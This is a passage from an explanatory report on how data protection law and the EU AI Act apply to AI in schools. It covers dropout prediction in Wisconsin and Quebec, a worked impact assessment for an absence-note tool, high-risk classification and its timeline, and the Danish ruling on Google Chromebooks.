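The Duisburg-Essen tool avoids most of these problems because its points do not count towards a grade. Its designer still treated it as high-risk under the EU AI Act, which generally covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes. Metzger used a paid Google service whose terms rule out training on the answers, and instructed the model to explain any lost points. Metzger also instructed it to ignore spelling and grammar, so that students writing in a second language would not lose points for their style.

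Metzger set the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies, to zero to prevent invented feedback. This makes the model more likely to repeat the same answer, but that answer can still be wrong. He also tested the tool and used students' responses to improve it, but none of the study's four research questions compares the tool's points with a teacher's marks. Before using such a tool for real grades, a school would need that comparison, including separate results for pupils who write in a second language.

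The Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools* applies to schools directly. It makes local authorities the data controllers and requires human oversight and explainability wherever AI makes decisions that significantly affect pupils, such as those on grading and progression. Authorities must also be able to retrieve, correct and delete personal data in the AI system, which would let a pupil get an essay mix-up corrected. However, the guidance does not define oversight, so a local authority that wants more than a teacher clicking "approve" will have to write its own rules, such as how many essays teachers must mark before they see the tool's score.

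## Predicting dropout from grades and absences

An early warning system estimates what a pupil may do years later, usually leave school without finishing, whereas a mark describes work she has already done. These systems spread quickly in the United States after 2007. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) cites a federal survey in which 52% of respondents had such a system by the 2014–15 school year.

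### How records become a list of names

A developer starts with former pupils and collects what their schools knew about them at, say, age 13, such as marks, absences, suspensions and family income. The developer also needs to know which of them finished school. A program then finds the weights that best fit those outcomes. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the result might look like this (the weights are invented):

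*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), where *z* = −4 + 0.08 × days absent + 0.5 × subjects failed

If Lena misses 20 days and fails one subject, *z* is −1.9 and her estimated risk *p* is 13%. If she misses 30 days and fails two subjects, the risk is 35%. The school also has to choose the risk level at which a pupil goes on the counsellor's list. With a cut-off of 30%, Lena would be listed only in the second case. The choice depends on staff time as much as on statistics, because a school with one counsellor cannot follow up on 200 pupils.

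The developer has to wait years to learn which pupils finished school. Wisconsin's model for eighth-graders (aged about 13) in 2020–21 was trained on data about pupils who were in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so its predictions relied on the warning signs staying the same. A small school district may have too few former pupils to train a model. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) describes how such districts can use data from other districts. That can improve the predictions, but the other districts then need a legal ground for sharing the records of pupils who gain nothing from it. A simple rule, such as an alert when a pupil's average falls below a certain level, needs no training data.

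### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a model screens 1,000 pupils, of whom 100 will drop out unless someone helps them. It detects 70% of those 100 and wrongly flags 15% of the other 900.

| | Will drop out | Will finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 135 | 205 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 765 | 795 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 205 flags (34%) are correct. The model wrongly flags a fairly small share of the pupils who will finish, but there are nine times as many of them as pupils who will drop out. A flag is still informative, because a flagged pupil has a 34% risk of dropping out, compared with under 4% for an unflagged pupil.

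The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common dropout is. If only 50 of the 1,000 pupils were going to drop out, roughly 20% of the same model's flags would be correct. A supplier's results from a city where many pupils leave early are therefore a poor guide to how the model would perform in a school where few do. Overall accuracy is even less useful. The model in the table classifies 83.5% of pupils correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 90% correctly.

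### What a wrong flag costs

If each flagged pupil has a 45-minute talk with a counsellor, talking to the 135 wrongly flagged pupils takes about 100 hours. Some of those pupils will probably benefit anyway. The 30 missed pupils may be worse off than before if staff assume that everyone who needs help is on the list.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026) illustrates both errors with an invented college adviser with a list of forty students. The software has flagged one of them largely because of her postcode, how she pays for college and the fact that her parents did not attend. She is doing well, but takes up a scarce appointment and gets the impression that she does not belong. An international student struggling in his third language is not on the list, because earlier international students mostly finished. The adviser learns about him only when he fails to register for the next term.

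A flag can harm a pupil if it lowers her teachers' expectations. A teacher who sees "high risk" next to a pupil's name might move her to an easier group or stop pushing her. If she then leaves early, the prediction counts as correct, and the next version of the model is trained on it. A prediction counts as an error when the flag brings help and the pupil stays. A school therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy alone whether using it helps pupils.

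*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is. This is persuasive where flagging pupils only labels them, but less so where it leads to tutoring they would not otherwise have had. A school can reduce the risk by showing the list of flagged pupils only to the staff who arrange support, and by deleting the scores once those staff have acted on them.

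### The score is new personal data

The model added a 13% risk of dropping out to Lena's record, which already contained 20 absences and a failed subject. Under the reasoning in the Nowak case, that score is personal data too, because it concerns her and the school uses it to decide how to treat her.

The school therefore needs a purpose and a lawful basis for the score itself, and must decide who may see it and for how long. A score is also harder to correct than an absence, because neither finishing school nor leaving would show that Lena's 13% risk was wrong.

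A regulator in Quebec examined the status of such scores in a case about the Val-des-Cerfs school service centre, a public body that runs schools. The centre had hired the consultancy Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton to build a model to identify sixth-graders (aged 11 or 12) at high risk of dropping out over the next three years. The regulator opened an investigation in February 2019, after a newspaper article about the project. Quebec's law on public bodies is separate from the GDPR but also limits the purposes for which they can use personal data.

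According to the decision of the Commission d'accès à l'information (2022), the model analysed more than 300 types of data from the centre's database. Before giving the consultancy a copy, the centre removed 80 data items, including names, contact details and usernames. The consultancy returned an Excel file that listed each pupil's file number, risk level and risk factors.

The centre described the records as de-identified. The commission agreed but held that the records were still personal data, because anyone with access to the centre's database could use a file number to identify the pupil.

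The commission allowed the centre to reuse the existing records without consent, because preventing dropout was directly linked to the original aim of helping pupils succeed. The dispute was mainly about whether producing the scores counted as a new collection of personal information. The centre argued that it was only making better use of data it already had. The commission found that producing the scores was a new collection, because the model did more than retrieve records. It produced information that a person could have worked out only with great difficulty and that could affect decisions about the pupil.

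The centre should therefore have told the parents. It replied that parents already received monthly information about any difficulties at school, but the commission did not consider this the same as telling them that an AI system had calculated their child's risk of dropping out. The GDPR can lead to a similar result even if the score does not count as a new collection of data, because Article 13(3) requires a controller to inform people before using their data for a new purpose.

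The commission's only order was for the centre to inform the parents of the pupils whose data had gone into the model. The centre had to explain the project, the new information about their children, who had seen it and the parents' rights to access and correct it. The commission also invited the centre to destroy the Excel file, which it had planned to keep for up to five years, and recommended a privacy impact assessment before any use in schools.

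The decision covers only the development of the model, because the centre had not yet worked out how staff would use it. The commission reminded the centre that it would have to show that collecting the scores was necessary and proportionate, but did not decide whether it was. By the time of the order, children who were in sixth grade when the newspaper article appeared were about 16, and the three years the model was supposed to predict had passed.

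In June 2023, the Commission d'accès à l'information (2023) recommended limits on the education minister's power to make school bodies use particular IT services, including AI systems. Such limits would matter for dropout models because a school required to use one can hardly judge whether it is necessary.

### What happened in Wisconsin

The most detailed evidence on whether these systems work comes from Wisconsin, which has no GDPR-style law. From 2012, the state calculated a score for almost every pupil in the middle grades. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the main inputs as attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school and state test results. The model also used demographic data, including race and family income. A school under the GDPR would have to meet an Article 9 condition to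 use data on ethnic origin.

The score estimated a pupil's chance of graduating on time, from 0 to 100. The state labelled pupils high-risk if their score plus a margin of error, usually about 3 points, was below 78.5. About 11% of pupils got this label.

Some of the data were poor evidence of a pupil's situation. The separate attendance rating was "high" risk for anyone who had missed more than 20 days for any reason, so a month in hospital counted the same as a month of truancy. When the pandemic cancelled the 2020 tests, the department reused the previous year's results, so it scored eighth-graders on tests they had taken in sixth grade.

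Perdomo and colleagues checked the eighth-grade predictions against what happened to about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. The labels thus separated pupils fairly well, but most of those labelled high-risk graduated on time. Some of them may have done so because the label brought them help. The rounded figures also suggest that the high-risk label missed at least half of the pupils who did not graduate on time. (Some of those pupils graduated later, so they were not all dropouts.)

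The scores underestimated every group's chance of graduating on time, but more so for White pupils. Among pupils whose real chance was 80%, White pupils had scores of around 35 and non-White pupils around 60. If schools helped the pupils with the lowest scores first, White pupils would get help before non-White pupils who needed it just as much.

Non-White pupils could also suffer more from the label. In 2019–20, 94% of White pupils in Wisconsin graduated on time, but only 75% of Black pupils did, so the system would probably flag a larger share of Black pupils. Suppose it flags 7 in 100 White pupils and 30 in 100 Black pupils, and 70% of the flagged pupils in each group graduate on time. Then about 5 in 100 White pupils and 21 in 100 Black pupils are wrongly flagged, even though a flag is equally reliable for both groups.

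To find out whether the labels improved graduation, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off, who had almost the same scores but different labels. They estimated that a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all. The estimate comes from 1,888 pupils near the cut-off, so it provides little evidence about those at the greatest risk.

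The effect may be uncertain partly because schools lacked the guidance or money to act on the scores. The state published a guide and offered training, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it did not prescribe what schools should do with a score. The state also did not systematically record what help pupils received, so it is impossible to tell whether poor predictions or a shortage of tutors limited the system's effect.

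Todd Feathers investigated the system for The Markup, a US news outlet, in April 2023. According to The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), the investigation found that the algorithms "don't work" and may negatively influence how educators see students of color. "Don't work" is too harsh, because the rankings were reasonably good, but the state could not show that they helped more pupils graduate. A student who had attended schools on the north side of Milwaukee told The Markup that the state should use the predictions to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling children.

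The academic evaluation by Perdomo and colleagues supports that student's idea. They found that the state could direct help just as effectively with information about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and average income, as with individual scores. Within a school, pupils' test scores, race and gender were only weakly related to whether they graduated. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Under the GDPR, these findings would make it hard for a ministry to argue that it needed a score for every child. The researchers caution against applying the result to places with a different social geography, and information about schools would not help a counsellor in one of those five schools decide which pupils to see first.

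García Mathewson (2023) writes in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that a civil rights report by the Center for Democracy & Technology used The Markup's findings as an example in September 2023. Wisconsin withdrew its dropout risk scores on 12 October. In its letter to school districts, the state's Department of Public Instruction said it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs, and did not mention accuracy or race. It told districts to keep using local data to prevent dropout. In August 2026, its website still listed the scores as unavailable and the system's future as under evaluation.

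### Whether the law should prohibit profiling

The Council of Europe's *Children's data protection in an education setting* (2021) recommends that states prohibit by law the profiling of children. States could make exceptions only if profiling is in the child's best interests or there is an overriding public interest, and only if the law provides safeguards. The guidelines are not binding and go further than the GDPR, which allows profiling that has a lawful basis. Article 22 of the GDPR usually does not apply if a counsellor reads the list and decides what to do.

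The guidelines treat risk prediction as a secondary use of data, separate from the teaching and care that families would reasonably expect. They also count predictions about groups as processing of personal data if they come from analysing large sets of pupil records, even if nobody plans to act on an individual. Directing help to whole schools instead of individual pupils might therefore still fall under data protection rules, though it would avoid labelling individual pupils.

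The main argument for allowing profiling is that teachers already make such predictions from memory, with their own biases. There is also some evidence that early warning systems help. In a trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, they slightly reduced chronic absence after a year. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* also reports fewer failed courses in the same trial, while Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions and low average marks. The Norwegian government's expert group argued that schools should also weigh the risk of not using pupil data to improve teaching.

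A dropout model could fit the Council of Europe's best-interests exception if flagged pupils reliably got help. To ensure this, a school would need to have tutors and counsellors available before buying the software, and to record what they did for each flagged pupil. Wisconsin ran its system for over a decade without collecting such records statewide.

### Norway's sandbox

Norway tried to settle the legal questions while a tool was still in development. Its data protection authority runs a regulatory sandbox, where it advises organisations on building AI systems lawfully. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) reports that the authority set up the sandbox in 2020 to take four projects a year.

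One of these was Activity Data for Assessment and Adaptation (AVT), which the sandbox reported on in March 2022. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *Reports from the sandbox projects* lists the participants as the association of Norwegian local authorities, Oslo's education agency and SLATE, a learning research centre at the University of Bergen. AVT used data from pupils' digital exercises to estimate their progress, show teachers the results and make recommendations. Although it was not designed to predict dropout, it still involved profiling and raises many of the same legal problems.

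The partners worked with the regulator on the legal basis, data minimisation, and the algorithm's transparency and how to explain it (SLATE, 2021). In Quebec, by contrast, the regulator asked its questions after reading about the model in a newspaper. The sandbox's conclusions are advice and do not count as approval, so a school that follows them could still break the law. The sandbox also did not settle the legal basis for learning analytics, which the government's expert group still found uncertain in 2023.

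In another sandbox project, Norway's welfare agency wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority concluded that the agency had a legal basis for using AI to support its decisions, but that laws seldom allow personal data to be used to develop a model. Similarly, a school's duty to help struggling pupils might justify scoring Lena, but not necessarily training the model on the records of pupils who left years ago.

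Even with a clear legal basis, a school would still have to consider whether such a tool is necessary. SLATE's *Activity data for Assessment and Adaptation* concluded that learning analytics offers new ways to adapt teaching to individual pupils, but that schools should not reduce education to solving problems alone. It also called for more research into what the technology adds for pupils and teachers. A school would need to know this before claiming that it could not do the job with less data.

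## Assessing the risks before a system is used

The GDPR requires a school to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts a risky use of data. Chelmer Valley wrote its DPIA too late, and Skellefteå's board went ahead without a proper one.

### When a DPIA is compulsory

Under Article 35, a controller must carry out a DPIA if a planned use of data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, especially if it involves new technology. The article gives three examples:

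- extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale use of special category data or criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when a use of data is likely to pose a high risk to people. This general test matters more to schools than the law's examples, because a single school's absence notes may not count as "large-scale". National regulators publish lists of uses that need a DPIA. The EU's regulators also agreed on nine warning signs in 2017, and two of them usually mean a DPIA is needed. One sign is data about vulnerable people, including children. Others are sensitive data, scoring and new technology, so almost any AI tool that scores pupils or processes their health data has at least two.

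The school, as controller, is responsible for the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), even if someone else writes it. The supplier must provide information for the assessment, but it has a commercial interest in the result, so the school should not simply sign the supplier's version. The data protection officer, whom every public authority must appoint, advises the school's management, which makes the decision. The school should also ask pupils and parents for their views where appropriate.

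If a high risk would remain despite the school's measures, Article 36 requires the school to consult the regulator before it starts using the system. The regulator has eight weeks to respond if it thinks the plan would break the law, and can take six more in complex cases. It can also ban the school from using the system. A school that wants to start on 1 September should therefore send its documents by late May. This delay gives schools a reason to rate the remaining risk as "medium" instead of "high", so the DPIA should explain each rating.

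### A DPIA for a tool that reads absence notes

Suppose Lena's school has 1,000 pupils and wants a tool that reads the notes parents send when a child is absent. The tool suggests an absence code and alerts the safeguarding lead if a note seems to reveal a serious problem. Office staff now do both jobs, reading about 50 notes a day.

A school starts a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) by tracing where the data go. Suppose a mother writes in the school's app that her daughter Lena has another migraine and has slept badly since her father moved out. The note goes to the student information system, then to the AI tool's supplier, and perhaps to another company that runs the language model. An alert also goes to a staff inbox, and the supplier logs the alert. For each place, the school records who can read the note, which country it is held in and when the school or company deletes it.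 The note contains health data about Lena and information about her father, who may not know the school has it.

The school then asks whether it needs each of the tool's functions. It does not need AI to choose absence codes, because parents could select "illness" or "medical appointment" from a list. A list would also stop many parents from describing symptoms, which the school does not need to know.

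The alerts are harder to replace. The school could add a box for parents who want a call, and have the register notify staff after, say, five absences in a month. Neither option requires software to read private messages. A parent hiding a problem will not tick the box, but is also unlikely to mention it in a note. The tool's advantage is therefore limited to notes that mention something serious in passing and that busy staff overlook.

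The school then assesses the risks to pupils and families. It receives about 9,500 notes a year. Suppose 20 of them reveal a serious problem, and the tool detects 16 of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would send about 206 alerts a year, only 16 of them correct. A wrong alert could put a family under suspicion because of an awkward phrase, and parents who write in a second language may be flagged more often. The four missed notes are more dangerous if office staff have stopped reading the notes themselves. Parents who learn that software analyses their messages may also start writing just "ill", so the school would know less than before.

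The school looks for ways to reduce each risk. It could remove names before sending the notes, show alerts only to the safeguarding lead, and delete dismissed alerts so they never enter a pupil's record. The most important measure is for staff to keep reading every note, but the tool would then save no time, and most of its alerts would still be wrong.

On these figures, the school should refuse the tool and use the list, the box and the absence rule instead. It could reconsider if the supplier showed that the tool finds many notes that staff miss. If the school wanted the tool to replace human reading, the missed notes would probably leave a high risk, and the school would have to consult the regulator. A school that buys such a tool has to review the DPIA when the risk changes, for example if the supplier adds a score for each family.

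### How the EU AI Act sorts school systems

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by their intended purpose, whether or not they use personal data. It bans a few practices and sets strict rules for high-risk systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for the four education entries:

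| Entry | Example of a high-risk system | Example outside the high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and assignment to schools | Software that assigns children to state schools by address and siblings | A chatbot that explains admission requirements |
| Evaluating learning | A tool that proposes marks counting towards a final grade | A pronunciation tool for practice |
| Assessing the right level of education | A tool that recommends a placement for pupils with special needs | Course suggestions based on interests that pupils enter themselves |
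| Monitoring tests | Software that watches for cheating in an exam | A plagiarism check on homework |

For the second entry, the draft guidelines distinguish marks that count towards a final result from feedback that helps pupils learn. Under this reading, the Duisburg-Essen feedback tool would not be high-risk, although its designer treated it as high-risk. The draft also excludes tutoring systems that adjust the difficulty of exercises. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Act, because the entry covers learning outcomes "used to steer the learning process" (reproduced in Limante, 2026, in *AI in Education*). The guidelines are not yet final, so a school should be cautious about relying on the exclusion.

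A teacher's involvement does not change a system's risk class under the EU AI Act. A marking tool for final grades is high-risk even if a teacher reads every essay. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not apply if a teacher genuinely decides the grade.

A supplier can exempt a listed system that only does a narrow or preparatory task, such as averaging marks or sorting application forms, unless it profiles people. Some of the draft's examples stretch this exemption. One tool analyses a pupil's keystrokes after a human supervisor suspects cheating, and this analysis looks very much like profiling. Another compares a candidate's face with an identity document before an exam. Even if that check is exempt under the AI Act, the GDPR's rules on biometric data still apply.

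The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A camera system that flags pupils who look bored or anxious during a lesson is therefore illegal, even with consent. A system used in a pupil's medical treatment could qualify for the exception, but the European Commission notes that it might still be high-risk. The Act defines emotion recognition systems as those that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, so the ban probably does not cover software that judges the tone of a written absence note.

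### Attendance and other uses that are not listed

A plain attendance system is not high-risk, and if it only stores teachers' entries and counts absences, it is probably not an AI system. A register that uses facial recognition can be high-risk, because Annex III separately lists remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement. Software that identifies thirty pupils from a class photograph, as in Paraná, would probably qualify. A canteen fingerprint reader would not, because the pupil takes an active part by placing her finger on it.

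The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives 31 examples of systems inside and outside the high-risk rules, but surprisingly, none is a dropout prediction model. A model that decides which level a pupil may enter would fall under the third entry on the high-risk list. One that only gives a counsellor a list of names is closer to the progress-tracking software that the draft guidelines exclude. Although it profiles pupils, profiling alone does not make a system high-risk. It only prevents a supplier from exempting a system that is already on the list.

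The absence-note tool is not on the list either, even though it would analyse thousands of messages about children's health. The AI Act's classes are therefore a poor guide to whether a school needs a DPIA.

### What a school must do as the user of a high-risk system

Most of the Act's duties fall on the supplier, but Article 26 gives some to the user, called the deployer. A school that uses a high-risk marking tool for final grades must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the tool. It must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. Blurred scans of handwritten essays, for instance, might not be good enough.

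The school must also monitor how the tool performs, stop using it if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. It must tell pupils that it uses the tool to make or support decisions about them. If the school is a public authority, it must also check that the tool is in the EU's database of high-risk systems.

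A school can take on the supplier's much heavier duties by accident. If it sets up a general chatbot to mark final exams, it changes the chatbot's purpose and may become the provider of a high-risk system. The school would then have to write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help, but the amended Act exempts it if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

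Many schools will also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services (*Article 27*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The school describes how, how often and for how long it will use the system, whom it could harm, who oversees it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The school must then notify the authority that supervises AI products, but does not have to wait for approval.

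The FRIA overlaps heavily with the DPIA, which covers risks to people's rights and freedoms in general. The FRIA puts more emphasis on matters such as access to education and discrimination. If the DPIA already answers a question, the school can refer to that part or copy it into the FRIA. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written for public bodies by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases.

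### What applies in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties shortly before they were due to start. It is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR.

| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| DPIA and prior consultation under the GDPR | 25 May 2018 |
| Ban on emotion recognition in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Support for staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
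| Transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including the FRIA | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

In December 2026, a school that uses AI to mark final exams has no duty under the AI Act to oversee the tool, keep its logs or carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It still needs a data protection impact assessment if the GDPR requires one, and Article 22 of the GDPR still limits automated decisions. The AI Act's weaker literacy rule requires the school to support its staff in learning about AI, but not to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

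The high-risk rules will cover a system first sold in the EU before 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption depends on when that model of the system was first sold, so it would still apply if a school bought an unchanged version in 2029. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, both supplier and user must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside a marking tool would count as a significant change.

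The delay happened mainly because technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Suppliers need standards to show that their products comply, so this is a good reason to give them more time. It is a weaker reason to give schools more time, because they can name a trained overseer or tell pupils about a marking tool without a European standard.

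The new Article 4a, an amendment that already applies, could help schools test their tools. It lets suppliers and users process special category data to detect and correct bias, such as lower marks for pupils from one ethnic group. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must not share the data with other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article does not require users to run these tests.

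### Scotland's guidance

The AI Act does not apply to Scottish schools as users, but the Scottish Government asks for some of the same things. In its guidance, it tells local authorities to complete a DPIA before introducing any AI tool that processes personal data, though it adds that a DPIA is mandatory only where the risk is high. The DPIA should cover the data involved, bias, profiling, automated decisions, transfers abroad and checks on the supplier. A checklist then covers steps such as training staff, signing a contract with the supplier and preparing for breaches.

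The guidance is easier to use than the AI Act because it does not depend on whether a tool is on a list. A dropout model and the absence-note tool would both need an assessment. But its checklist for the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) omits the question that decided the invented case: whether the school could achieve the same purpose less intrusively. An authority could complete every item and still buy a tool it does not need. The guidance also has no separate fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), so the DPIA has to cover effects on pupils' education as well as their data.

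### Whether a single school can do this work

A large school might manage one careful data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but few schools could do one for every tool they use. If a school has 20 AI tools and each DPIA takes three days, the first round takes 60 working days. A small primary school is unlikely to have anyone who can test a language model or check where a supplier sends pupils' data. Hundreds of schools may also ask the same supplier the same questions, and no single school buys enough to insist on a full answer.

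The law allows schools to share much of the assessment work. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, one data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can cover several similar uses that carry similar risks. If a legislature assessed a specific use when passing the law that authorises it, schools usually do not need to repeat the DPIA. Article 27 of the AI Act lets organisations using an AI system rely on earlier fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) in similar cases. In Scotland, a local authority can assess a product once for all its schools. The Netherlands has carried out national assessments of widely used cloud products.

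England may try a related approach. In November 2026 the Department for Education was consulting on a safety certification scheme for education technology and AI products. A national body could examine a product's security, data flows and error rates far better than a head teacher could, and suppliers would find that body harder to ignore. Its assessors would have to repeat the work whenever the supplier changed the product, which may happen several times a year with AI tools.

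A shared assessment cannot cover everything, since the risks also depend on how each school uses the product. The same marking tool is much riskier when used for final grades than for practice essays. It would make sense for the national body to publish its findings and recommended settings, and for each school to add a few pages on why it is using the tool, what the alternatives are and which staff will oversee it. Even if the absence-note tool had a certificate, Lena's school would have to work out whether its safeguarding lead had time to investigate an alert every day.

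## Suppliers: cloud platforms, contracts and the training of AI on pupil data

When a school has assessed an AI tool and decided to buy it, the GDPR requires a contract that binds the supplier to the conditions the school assumed. The supplier is meant to follow the school's instructions, but in practice a small school accepts terms that Google or Microsoft wrote for customers worldwide. Regulators in Denmark, Iceland and Austria have found that suppliers used pupil data for their own purposes under such arrangements.

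### What the contract must say

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a school may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protecting the data. The contract must describe the processing: what it is for, how long it lasts, which types of data it involves and whose data they are. It must also require the supplier to:

- use the data only on the school's documented instructions, including for transfers outside the EU
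- keep the data secure and bind its staff to confidentiality
- hire another company to process the data (a sub-processor) only with the school's authorisation
- help the school answer requests from families, report breaches and assess risks
- delete or return the data at the end, as the school chooses
- give the school the information it needs to check all this, and allow audits

The rule on sub-processors matters a great deal for AI tools. The maker of Lena's marking tool may rent its language model from a second company, which runs the model on a third company's servers. The marking company must pass its own duties down the chain, and it remains liable to the school if a sub-processor fails to meet them. If the school has given general permission to use sub-processors, the supplier must tell it about each change so that it can object.

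If a contract lets the supplier use pupil data "to improve our services", the supplier is a controller for that use, whatever role the contract assigns it. The supplier then needs its own lawful basis, and the school needs one for handing over the data. Schools can easily overlook the second requirement, which became the central problem in Denmark.

### When data leave the EU

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A transfer can happen even if the files stay on a server in Dublin, for example when a support engineer outside the area opens one. The simplest legal basis for a transfer is a decision by the European Commission that the destination protects data adequately. In 2023 the Commission adopted one for US companies that join the Data Privacy Framework. Otherwise the parties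 can use standard contract clauses, but they must check that the other country's law doesn't stop the clauses from protecting the data.

Suppliers' contracts often include a vague right to transfer data abroad "in special cases". *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark* (Goldschmieding, 2026) reports the Danish regulator's January 2026 answer on such terms. The regulator treats the controller as having accepted these transfers unless the controller has listed every permitted transfer or told the supplier not to act on the vague wording. A municipality that leaves the clause as it is could face criminal liability. The regulator advises controllers to ask the supplier what the clause means, and then either remove it or forbid the transfers.

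### A YouTube post in Helsingør

According to The Local (2024), the Danish case began when a friend borrowed an eight-year-old boy's school computer and posted a message on YouTube. The boy's father found his son's name and school visible on the site and complained in 2019. DKNYT, a Danish news service for local government, reports that the municipality of Helsingør brought the matter to the regulator in 2020. The regulator criticised the municipality and ordered it to assess the risks of the Google products its schools were using.

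The assessment did not satisfy the regulator, which on 14 July 2022 banned Helsingør from processing personal data with Google Chromebooks (cheap laptops that run Google's operating system) and Google Workspace for Education, the package of email, documents and storage that pupils used on them. It also suspended related transfers to the United States. Helsingør had until 3 August to stop and to delete data it had already transferred (Corrales Compagnucci, 2024, *Danish DPA Banned the Use of Google Chromebooks and Google Workspace*). The regulator expected many of its conclusions to apply to other municipalities with the same set-up (EDPB, *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace*).

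The ban lasted less than two months. The regulator suspended it on 8 September, after Helsingør had itself identified unlawful uses and risks it had not dealt with. The regulator instead ordered the municipality to clarify the contract, map the data flows, update the impact assessment and set a timetable for fixing any remaining problems. By late October, 52 other municipalities had received the same orders.

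KL, the association of Danish municipalities, took over the negotiations. In June 2023 it sent the regulator, Datatilsynet, an answer with 32 annexes, which contained the first adequate description of who did what with the pupils' data. Datatilsynet's decision on that material, *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024), describes Google as a processor for the content of Workspace, such as pupils' documents, and a controller for "service data", mostly diagnostic data about how pupils used the products. For the Chrome browser and the laptops' operating system, Google was the controller for all data.

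The municipalities had no contract with Google for the browser or the operating system. Google's general terms of service applied instead, and these are a contract between Google and the users, in this case the pupils and their parents. An eight-year-old therefore had a contract with Google for the software on a laptop that his school had given him for lessons.

### Which purposes had a legal ground

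On 30 January 2024 the regulator decided which of Google's purposes the municipalities could share pupil data for. The municipalities relied on public task as their legal ground for sharing the data, so each purpose needed a basis in the Danish act on state schools.

| What Google used the data for | Covered by the school act? |
|---|---|
| Delivering the services | Yes |
| Making them more secure and reliable | Yes |
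| Communicating with municipalities and meeting legal duties | Yes |
| Maintaining and improving Workspace, the operating system and the browser | No |
| Measuring the performance of the operating system and the browser | No |
| Developing new features and services for them | No |

The act makes municipalities responsible for schools and governs their choice of teaching materials. When parliament passed it in 1993, its drafters expected computers to become part of every subject. On that basis, Datatilsynet accepted that the act covers the data Google needs to run a product safely. But more intrusive uses of data require clearer law, and the act did not clearly allow municipalities to use pupils' data to help Google develop its products.

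The distinction seems right for most of the data. Helsingør's pupils could not choose another laptop, and Google offers its browser to everyone, so the pupils were contributing to a commercial product because they had to attend school. But the distinction is hard to draw in places, because pupils also benefit when Google maintains the browser, and fixing a crash probably improves both its reliability and its performance.

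The regulator gave the municipalities until 1 August 2024 to comply and named three ways to do so. They could stop sending the data, which would probably require Google to build a technical way to cut off the flow. Google could stop using the data for the disputed purposes, or parliament could pass a clearer law. According to the summary by Datatilsynet (2024), schools must follow the rules even when they use a standard product, and neither the supplier's market position nor the product's useful functions justify breaking them.

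In June 2024, according to DKNYT, Google promised KL that it would stop collecting and using the pupils' data to maintain and improve its programs. The regulator approved the solution but still wanted clearer contracts.

### Where the Danish case stands

The dispute then moved to Google's sub-processors outside the EU. On 29 January 2026 the regulator issued "serious criticism" of 51 municipalities because their use of the products had breached the rules on lawfulness, transparency and the use of processors. Goldschmieding describes this as the last part of the case. The regulator imposed no new ban but issued two warnings. It said municipalities would probably break the law if they did not use the settings KL has specified, which switch off the uses that lack a legal ground, or if a sub-processor abroad could not give the data the same protection as in the EU.

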